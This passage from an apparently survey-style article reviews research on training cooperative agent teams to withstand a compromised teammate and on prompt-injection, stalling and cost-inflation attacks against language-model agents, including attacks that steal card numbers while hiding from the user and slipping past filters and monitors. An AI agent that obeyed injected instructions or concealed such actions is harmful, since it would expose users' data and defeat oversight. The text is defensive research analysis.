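Two papers report the team's reward but no separate measure of harm. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023; not the group that built DRAC) runs its tests on a coordination game, a food-gathering task and battles in StarCraft II. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a cooking game, a coin-collecting game and the card game Hanabi.

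Results like these compare quality with and without an attack, so they can't reveal a trade-off between quality and safety. In a cooking game, a team that serves nothing scores zero whether or not it burns down the kitchen. Researchers would have to define which outcomes count as harm before they could test a safety-only adversary. Safe reinforcement learning does this with a separate cost, for example for breaking a speed limit. A cooking game could likewise assign a cost whenever a cook carrying a hot pan walks into a teammate. Researchers could then train the same team against one adversary that lowers the reward and another that raises the cost.

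Still, the existing work bears on part of the question, because it helps show how much preparing for a fully opposed teammate lowers a team's quality when no teammate is compromised, and how much of that loss is avoidable.

### Suspecting everyone

M3DDPG, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, introduced, trains each agent as if all the others might turn against it at once. If Q is the agent's estimate of its future reward, the agent looks for the action aᵢ that solves

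maximise over aᵢ: [ minimum over the δⱼ of Q(aᵢ, and aⱼ + δⱼ for every other agent j) ]

Here δⱼ is a change to agent j's action, of size at most ε. Finding the exact minimum takes too much computation when actions are continuous, so the method approximates it. In four environments that mix cooperation and competition, the resulting agents did significantly better than those from earlier methods. *ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) takes a similar approach but searches for the worst way the other agents might update their policies.

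A small budget ε prepares the agent for teammates who deviate slightly, but not for a teammate whose every action an attacker chooses. A large ε makes every teammate an enemy, so the agent gains nothing by cooperating and has nothing to learn.

Li, Guo and colleagues ran into this when they used M3DDPG as a comparison. A large ε prevented training from converging in fully cooperative tasks, so they used the largest value that still allowed full cooperation. For the StarCraft battles this was only 0.01, applied to the probabilities of a teammate's actions. M3DDPG was built for continuous actions, so the adaptation may also have weakened it. The resulting agents cooperated well, but an attacker could easily sway them. In one battle, the compromised soldier walked away and two honest soldiers followed it, leaving the remaining one to face three enemies alone.

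### Replacing some of the members

A less drastic approach trains the team with a few real antagonists in it. *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) presents ARTS, which trains protagonists that do the task alongside antagonists that learn malicious behaviour. The protagonists learn to cope with failures, and the trained antagonists can be reused to test other teams. The paper evaluates both uses in a simulated factory.

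Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) varied the number of antagonists in their next method, RADAR, presented in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*. They objected that earlier work either assumed that no agent ever changes or fixed the number that do, in extreme cases leaving only one productive agent. RADAR trains competing teams of varying sizes and divides each team's expected reward among its members so that each can learn from its own contribution. In two cooperative tasks, it had better worst-case performance than the leading methods of the time when arbitrary agents changed.

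Varying the number of compromised agents might help a search like MaMa, whose personal assistant lost a lot of quality when the adversary controlled three agents in every attack. If the search mixed cases with zero, one, two and three compromised agents, the designer would have less reason to sacrifice quality on ordinary work to defend against the rarest case. Someone would have to choose how much weight to give each case.

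Liu and colleagues point out that retraining an agent against one attacker can leave it worse against others, so it may also help to vary the attacker's tactics, as ARLAS does for language models.

### What distrust costs

Li, Guo and colleagues use a coordination game simple enough to work out by hand how much suspicion lowers the score. Two agents play 100 rounds. In some rounds they succeed by choosing the same action and in others by choosing different ones. Suppose each success scores one point, and honest agents share a convention that specifies their actions in every round.

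An agent that always follows the convention scores 100 with an honest teammate, but a compromised teammate can predict its every move and hold it to 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin in every round is unpredictable, so it succeeds half the time whatever its teammate does. It scores 50 against an attacker, which is the maximum that Li, Guo and colleagues give for this game under attack. But it also scores only 50 with an honest teammate, where following the convention would score 100.

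A third rule is to follow the convention until the first failure and toss coins from then on. With an honest teammate who makes no mistakes, the team scores 100. An attacker does best by causing a failure in the first round, so that the team scores nothing in that round and 49.5 on average over the other 99. Waiting k rounds before causing the failure would raise the team's average total to 49.5 + k/2.

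| Honest agent's rule | Honest teammate | Compromised teammate | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the convention | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Follow the convention until the first failure | 100 | 49.5 | 74.75 |

An agent that assumes an attacker is always present tosses a coin and gives up 50 points in every game without one. An agent that knows how common attackers are but learns nothing during the game should follow the convention if fewer than half of the games contain an attacker and toss coins if more than half do. Only an agent that reacts to what its teammate does can score nearly as well as the better rule both with and without an attacker.

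The third rule is fragile, though, because a single accident makes two honest agents using it distrust each other for the rest of the game. If each slips up in 1% of rounds, they will score about 71 points on average instead of 100. An agent that estimates the probability that its teammate is compromised, and can lower that estimate as well as raise it, could avoid some of this loss.

### Learning whom to trust

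The method that Li, Guo and colleagues propose, EIR-MAPPO, gives each agent such a probability for its teammates. It adds this to MAPPO, a widely used method for training cooperative teams. Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each game, the program decides who is compromised. Half the time nobody is. Otherwise it picks one agent at random.
2. A small network with a memory reads what each honest agent has seen and estimates the probability that each teammate is compromised. The true answer is available during training, so the program can correct the estimates.
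3. Each honest agent chooses its action using both its observations and these estimates, and learns to raise the team's reward.
4. The compromised agent learns to lower it. The program updates this adversary more often than the honest agents, so that they face something close to the best attack on their current behaviour.

In a team of four, each agent is compromised in 12.5% of games. An agent that knows it is honest should therefore start with a probability of 0.125 / 0.875, or about 14%, that any given teammate is compromised, and a 57% probability that all of them are honest. M3DDPG starts from a much more pessimistic assumption.

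In the formal version, θ stands for who is compromised, H for what the agents have seen so far, and V for the team's expected reward. Li, Guo and colleagues interpret the earlier methods as solving

maximise over policies: E over p(θ) of [ minimum over attacks of V(θ) ]

where p(θ) is a fixed set of odds. EIR-MAPPO replaces p(θ) with p(θ | H), the odds given what has happened so far. Game theorists call the first solution ex ante and the second ex interim.

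They prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist when the numbers of agents, states and actions are finite. The equilibrium policies may have to be random, as in the coin-tossing example, where any predictable choice loses to the attacker. They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst attacker, whichever agent is compromised, because the agents eventually work out which one it is.

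Detecting a traitor only eventually is a problem for safety. An attacker in the coordination game gains half a point by surprising its teammate, then faces a suspicious one for 99 rounds. If the surprise were an email containing the traveller's card number, the later suspicion would help very little. A compromised planner could behave perfectly for thirty messages and do all its damage in the thirty-first. The shared reward hides the difference between these cases because it adds up many small gains and losses, so a method that detects traitors quickly on average gets a high score. A team of agents that can take irreversible actions would need some suspicion from the start, at least for those actions. MaMa's approval chains work roughly this way, since they check a booking whether or not any agent has misbehaved.

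#### The results with and without an attack

After training, Li, Guo and colleagues froze each team and trained a new attacker against each member in turn. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three tasks (50 in the coordination game, 1.0 in food gathering and 20 in StarCraft). It was about as robust as an ideal version whose agents are told who is compromised. Without an attack, its reward was similar to ordinary MAPPO's.

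The comparison with the ex ante version is the most informative because that version differs only in lacking beliefs, and it was less robust. In StarCraft, its agents split their fire between two enemies instead of killing one. In one battle, the compromised soldier advanced, and two teammates at about half health apparently took this for help and retreated. The enemy then killed a third teammate who was already weak. With beliefs, the agents concentrated their fire, and healthy soldiers shielded wounded ones.

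EIR-MAPPO's advantage also held under milder threats. Li, Guo and colleagues tested random actions, noise in one agent's observations, and attackers trained against other teams. Averaged over all the threats, EIR-MAPPO beat the comparison methods by 5.8% in the coordination game, 5.9% in food gathering and 25.5% in StarCraft, although it was not trained on noisy observations. RMAAC, a defence designed for such noise, withstood it but failed when an attacker controlled a teammate's actions.

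So a team can be protected against a fully opposed teammate without losing much clean quality, but several features of the experiment made this easier. During training, the program saved a new version of the team only if it was more robust and had not lost reward in ordinary play. This rule resembles the minimum usefulness levels in Evolution Under Fire, and it means that the good clean results come partly from selection as well as from beliefs.

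The tasks also gave a traitor little opportunity for disruption. In StarCraft, four soldiers fought three enemies, so the three honest soldiers could still fight on equal terms, and the compromised one couldn't shoot its teammates. In food gathering, collisions were switched off so that the attacker couldn't block anyone's path. The traitor was left mainly with deception, which agents can counter well by learning whom to ignore. That defense works poorly when the team depends on something only the traitor can do, such as booking hotels.

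### Sabotage that teaches nothing

In many cooperative tasks, blocking the work is much easier. Lauffer and colleagues study what happens to training when the adversary can do this. They use the term "self-sabotage" for behaviour that goes against an agent's own interests in the original game. The table shows a small game like those they use to explain self-sabotage. The learning agent picks a row, its partner picks a column, and both get the number in the cell.

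| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner that minimises the reward always plays E. The learner then gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing about whether to play A or B. PAIRED was designed to avoid the same problem in mazes, where an adversary can put the goal behind a wall.

Lauffer and colleagues keep the opposed payoff and restrict the adversary's behaviour instead. If O is the adversary's objective, π its policy, and π′ a policy that a partner might have, the adversary solves

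maximise over π: O, subject to: π is a best response to at least one π′

The adversary's behaviour must make sense with at least one possible partner. E fails this test because it is the worst column in both rows. C and D pass because C is the best choice with a partner who plays A, and D with one who plays B. If the learner always plays A, the adversary can still lower its payoff by playing D, but the learner can now improve by playing B more often. It ends up choosing A and B with equal probability, which guarantees it an average payoff of 0.5 against any partner who passes the test.

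#### How rational policy gradient works

It is difficult to check directly whether a neural network's policy is a best response to another policy. Rational policy gradient avoids this check by giving the adversary a training partner, called the manipulator. The adversary is trained only to do well with the manipulator, so its own learning is entirely cooperative. The manipulator has the hostile goal, and it plays so that the adversary learns habits that will fail with the real victim. To do this, it calculates how its behaviour will change the adversary's next learning step. The program discards the manipulator after training.

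The clearest example comes from a cooking game set in a cramped kitchen, where a policy trained with copies of itself scored 240, but only 4.6 against an adversary trained in this way. The victim's policy relied on both cooks going round the kitchen clockwise. The manipulator had trained the adversary to go anticlockwise, so the two kept getting in each other's way even though the adversary wasn't deliberately blocking anything.

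The restriction also changed the results when Lauffer and colleagues trained pairs of cooks to differ from one another. The existing method, adversarial diversity, rewards each pair for doing well together and badly with members of other pairs. Its pairs scored 240 together and 1.25 when mixed. The mixed score was low because the cooks stood in front of the plate dispenser whenever they had a partner from another pair, so the gap was not evidence of great diversity. CoMeDi, an earlier attempt to prevent such sabotage, had the same problem, with scores of 220 and 2. With rational policy gradient, both scores were 240.

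CoMeDi is designed to stop agents from telling whether they are with their usual partner. Lauffer and colleagues argue that this can't work in general, because sabotage is possible even in a game with one move and no observations. In a version of the coin game where one square costs both players reward, CoMeDi's agents deliberately moved onto that square.

#### A comparison that changes only the adversary

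Lauffer and colleagues also trained agents with and without the restriction in the coin game, where two players score up to 1 by collecting the same colour and neither can see where the other is. They then attacked the trained agents with an ordinary opposed adversary and with two adversaries that obeyed the restriction. One of these two minimised the victim's reward, and the other maximised its regret, PAIRED's measure of how much better another agent would have done. The table gives the victim's average reward.

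| Victim's training | Unrestricted attack | Restricted, minimises reward | Restricted, maximises regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Opposed adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposed adversary, restricted | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED, restricted | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

With both adversarial training and PAIRED, agents learned little or nothing without the restriction but did well with awkward partners when it was applied. This is unusually direct evidence that a fully opposed adversary can be a bad training partner in a team, and that restricting it can help. These experiments concern only task reward.

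The top row shows that testing against one learned attack can overstate an agent's robustness. An agent trained with copies of itself looks almost invulnerable to the reward-minimising attack, but the regret attack reduces its score to 0.16. A perfect reward-minimiser under the same restriction would have found that weakness or a worse one. The learned one didn't, so the attacker's payoff affected how well its search worked as well as what it searched for. The cost-maximising attackers of cars and drones had a similar problem.

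The unrestricted attack reduces every score to 0, and no training helps, because nobody can score if their partner refuses to collect coins. The restricted adversary, whose behaviour must suit some honest partner, is a better model of an honest agent with unfamiliar habits, such as one running on a new model after an upgrade, than of a compromised agent. An attacker who has taken over a planner doesn't care whether its behaviour would suit an honest partner, and could sensibly stand in front of the plate dispenser to sabotage the other cook.

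Whether an agent search should include sabotage depends on what the designer can change. The cooks can't do anything about a blocked dispenser, but a designer who can alter the kitchen might add a second one, like the backup agents in the hypothetical redundant travel team. As with regret, a search could set aside attacks that defeat every design, but it should still report the harm they do.

The restriction still allows an adversary to make threats that would benefit it against a timid partner. In a game of chicken, where the worst outcome is for neither driver to give way, driving straight on is the best response to a partner who swerves. The restricted and the unrestricted adversary both drive straight on, and the victim learns to swerve.

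Rational policy gradient also has practical drawbacks. It made diversity training about three times slower, its noisy estimates require large batches of games, and there is no proof that the adversaries it trains are rational. Lauffer and colleagues describe two other attempts from 2025 to stop self-sabotage. Caroline Wang and colleagues mix situations from games with usual and unusual partners, and Paresh Chaudhary and colleagues use a generative model to limit which partners the adversary can imitate.

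### Attackers with partial control

An adversary can also be limited in how often it controls an agent. In Liu and colleagues' model, the attacker controls the agent with probability ε at each step, and otherwise the agent follows its original policy. The attacker still minimises the victim's reward, so the game remains zero-sum. A small ε makes the attack harder to notice because the agent mostly behaves as usual. In simulated sumo wrestling, the limited attackers won as often as unlimited ones and behaved much less strangely.

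Liu and colleagues prove that a small ε also limits the damage. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, the victim's total reward changes by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, this guarantee is meaningless once ε reaches 0.5%, because the bound is 20,000 · ε and the highest possible total is only 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when γ is close to 1, so real losses may well be much smaller.

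Partial control plausibly describes a planner in an agent team that usually follows its instructions but sometimes obeys a malicious sentence in its context. Even a tight bound on lost reward would be weak evidence of safety in that case. If the planner sends 20 messages and the attacker has an independent 5% chance of controlling each, there is a 64% chance that at least one is malicious. The trip will probably still turn out fine, but one malicious message is enough to give away the card number.

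## What attackers of agent systems aim for

The adversary in a design search represents the attackers that the finished system will face, who can have different goals. A thief who uses the travel team to collect card numbers benefits when a trip goes well, because a satisfied traveller has little reason to check for fraud, while a competitor who wants the service to look unreliable benefits only when trips go wrong. Published attack studies cover both goals, but their measures of success are often hard to compare.

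### Harm that the user doesn't notice

Some studies assume a safety-only adversary, whose goal doesn't include the user's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the agent carries out the attacker's action, whatever happens to the user's request. In one example, the agent ignores the user's question about a calendar event and only sends the attacker's email. The best attack method succeeded in 45.2% of cases with a small Qwen model and about 5% with GPT-5. The paper reports task completion only for runs without attacks, so its figures don't show how often a user would still have got a normal result during an attack.

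*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presents AutoInject, an attack program that earns one reward for achieving the attacker's goal and another for leaving the user's task completed. AutoInject adds the two rewards, whereas *Evolution Under Fire* keeps only attacks that achieve both goals. The table gives percentages for AgentDojo, with Claude tested only on the banking tasks. The last column shows the success rate of the best ready-made attack.

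| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, AutoInject | Attack success, AutoInject | Attack success, best ready-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.5 | 41.8 | 58.0 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 39.2 | 60.4 | 48.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 80.4 | 90.2 | 11.5 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.0 | 98.5 | 12.6 | 5.7 |

Three of the four models completed more tasks under attack than without one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward for task completion, but repeated attempts probably explain part of it. The program could try up to 260 attacks on each case and stopped early only when one achieved both goals, so the user's task had many more chances to succeed than in ordinary use.

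The two rates also don't determine how often the user and the attacker both succeeded in the same case. For Gemini the rates add up to 99.8%, so in principle every successful attack could have ruined the user's task. For Claude they add up to 111.1%, so both must have succeeded in at least 11.1% of cases, which is nearly nine in ten of the successful attacks.

AutoInject can run without its reward for task completion, which requires knowing whether the user's task succeeded. A real attacker often can't find that out, so Chen and colleagues also developed attacks on GPT-5-nano and reused them on other models without feedback from those models. On banking tasks with a single attack goal, three of the four other models completed at least as many tasks as they did without an attack. Across different kinds of tasks, however, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 75.0% to 37.5% and Gemini 2.5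 Flash's fell from 50.0% to 6.7%, although this test had only eight cases. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may therefore unintentionally make the user's task fail. The adversary in a design search gets feedback on task completion, so it may preserve tasks better than the attackers it represents.

Hiding an attack is also a different goal from preserving the task. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, divide successful attacks by whether the agent's final message reveals them. On LLaMA-3.3-70B, their attack and an older one both succeeded in about 32% of cases. Their attack succeeded with no sign of it in the final message in 23.8% of all cases, compared with 2.6% for the older one.

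But the attack greatly reduced completion of the user's tasks. With Qwen3-235B, it succeeded in 55.4% of cases and stayed out of the final message in 36.0%, while task completion fell from 89.7% to 35.1%. Completion also fell on the other three models. The share of hidden attacks may be a little high, because Lee and colleagues told the language model that judged the messages to treat doubtful cases as hidden. Even when the final message doesn't reveal the attack, the user may still find out from a bank statement.

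Sometimes the harmful action is part of the work. *AgentTrap* (2026) tests agents that use third-party add-ons. Attacks succeeded most often when the malicious step looked like normal setup or packaging, and the agents often carried it out as part of the user's request. Reward-maximising attackers of simulated cars caused harm similarly, by making the cars do too much of what their owners wanted.

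### Attacks on time, money and availability

Other attackers want to stop the system from working. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that freeze an agent's computer or leave a shopping agent clicking forever on a button that does nothing. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025), one attacker tries to keep a team of agents from answering any questions.

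*CORBA* (Zhou, Li et al., 2025) measured how far such a failure spreads through a team. The attack starts with one agent and aims to get every agent it can reach stuck repeating useless output. Depending on the model and the software, it blocked 63% to 100% of the agents in teams of three and 30% to 92% in teams of ten. It blocked 92% to 98% of agents when one central agent connected all the others, compared with 67% to 75% in randomly connected teams. MaMa's software company is similarly centralised, with every message going through the chief executive. However, CORBA's agents were having open-ended conversations, so these figures measure blocked agents, not lost work. The models tested are also old by now.

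An attacker can also run up a system's costs while its tasks still succeed. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker maximises the text the agent generates while keeping the user's chance of task success above a set minimum. The increase in average output per request ranged from about 66-fold to 658-fold, the latter from 87 tokens (pieces of words) to 57,255. With one Llama model, 96.2% of attacks inflated the output and left the task correctly completed, compared with a task success rate of 98.1% without an attack. Common filters and monitors seldom detected the attack.

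OTora, an attack program that Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) built, aims to slow agents down. It made agents produce up to ten times as much reasoning and slowed them by an order of magnitude, while their accuracy stayed close to normal. The attack requires a correct result because an agent that fails may stop early, which limits the delay. Li and colleagues count an early failure as a successful defence, but an attacker who wants to ruin a traveller's holiday would count it as a success.

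In *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025), the cloud provider's safeguards intercepted every simple denial-of-service attempt before it reached the agents. A design search may not need to prepare for attacks that the provider already stops. Relying on the provider is riskier for attacks like those in *Beyond Max Tokens*, where every request looks legitimate and the answer is correct.

A safety-only adversary has no reason to stall a run or drive up its cost, because such a run still gets a high safety score. A fully opposed adversary would look for stalls, which lower attacked quality, but it could miss an expensive run that ends in a perfect trip if the quality score ignores cost, as MaMa's does. To defend against attacks on cost, the designer has to include cost or delay in the score, or set a limit that makes the task fail when a run spends too much. MaMa's limit of 50 messages and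 tool calls partly does this, but it doesn't restrict the length of each message.

For some systems, disruption is itself a safety failure. A traveller can book another hotel, but an agent that monitors a patient's heart or a power plant's cooling system can cause a disaster by doing nothing. If it normally raises an alarm within 30 seconds, a tenfold slowdown could delay the alarm by up to five minutes, which may be too late. Shutting down at the first suspicious message protects the travel team's safety score, but it would be dangerous here because it would leave the patient or plant unmonitored.

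The safety score for such a system should therefore count late and missing alarms. A safety-only adversary would then try to delay the agent, and its attacks would be much more like those of a fully opposed adversary. So before choosing between the two adversaries, a designer needs to decide which failures to act count as harm.

### When a weak agent looks safe

A low attack success rate can mean that an agent resists attacks or that it is too incompetent to carry them out. Suppose two travel-booking AI agents obey every malicious instruction they read, but one completes 95% of the tasks it attempts and the other 60%. If the attacker's tasks are about as hard as the user's, attacks will succeed about 95% of the time against the first agent and 60% against the second, so the second will look safer even though neither resists attacks.

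*OpenART Arena*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), provides the largest set of results for studying this problem. (This is not the group that built AutoInject.) It combines 15 agent programs, such as Claude Code and Aider, with five models, for 75 configurations. The tasks are long, with a median of 97 tool calls. An attack counts as successful only if both a fixed program and a language-model judge confirm it, and 85.0% of attacks met that standard.

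Which model an agent runs and the share of tasks it completes without an attack together explain 91.3% of the variation in attack success. The model alone explains 73.6%. The completion rate adds about 18 points, which is roughly two thirds of the variation among agents that run the same model.

Among agents with the same model, those that complete more tasks usually carry out more attacks too. Aider has the lowest completion rate with every model. On average, it completed 70.7% of tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 59.1% of the time. The other 14 agents completed 83% to 92% of tasks, and attacks on them succeeded 79% to 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues warn that Aider's attack results need to be read with its weaker performance in mind. Much of the link between task completion and attack success depends on Aider, since the correlation between the average scores is 0.84 with Aider and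 only about 0.3 without it.

Across models, the link runs the other way.

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.9 | 94.7 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 80.8 | 94.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks and was by far the hardest to attack, so its resistance can't come from incompetence. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a more capable agent isn't necessarily easier to exploit. The completion part of the 91.3% figure describes differences between agents that use the same model, so the figure doesn't mean that competent agents are less safe.

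Two smaller studies support the explanation that weak agents fail at the attacker's task. One of them, *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), tested Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build on requests that carried web attacks. Each agent let through 38 to 40 of the 44 attacks. The observed differences between agents came from errors in carrying out the requests, not from selective refusals, and similar errors disrupted the agents' legitimate work.

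*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control physical equipment. With GPT-6 Astra, attack success rose from 72.2% at low reasoning effort to 75.0% at medium and 94.3% at high, and the model never refused. Judging by the percentages, each setting had about 36 runs, so the difference between low and medium may be a single run. The increase at high effort is less likely to be chance.

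An agent's incompetence can lower attack success in one setting but raise it in another. In *MobileProbe* (2026), attacks on phone agents succeeded more often on tasks that the agents failed even without an attack. An agent that has lost track of its task may be easier to mislead, particularly if the attacker's goal takes fewer steps than the user's.

Researchers have several ways to tell whether an agent resisted an attack or was unable to carry it out. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) excludes runs in which the agent is too weak to reach the malicious content, and counts partly completed attacks as successes. If 40 of 100 runs never reach the content and 30 of the other 60 end in a successful attack, the attack success rate is 50% instead of 30%. *AgentDojo* checks whether an agent can achieve the attacker's goal when a user asks for it directly, and *Evolution Under Fire* does the same with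 validator utility.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also reports attack success only among runs that completed the user's task. This rate is a useful estimate of how often users who get the right result are harmed anyway, but it leaves out every attack that ruined the task. If 60 of 100 runs complete the task and 15 of those contain a successful attack, the rate is 25%, even if attacks also succeed in 30 of the other 40 runs. Using this rate as the only measure of safety would miss attacks that ruin the task, as would testing only against a quality-preserving adversary.

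None of these studies shows how common each goal is among real attackers. Researchers tend to choose goals that a program can check, such as whether an email went out, and they have good reasons to study attacks that nobody has tried before. *AgentTrap* states that it aims to cover many kinds of harm and doesn't estimate how often each occurs. The number of papers about theft or disruption is therefore a poor guide to how heavily to weight each in an adversary's payoff. Incident records from similar services would be a better guide, but they would underrepresent attackers who avoid being reported by keeping the user's task working.
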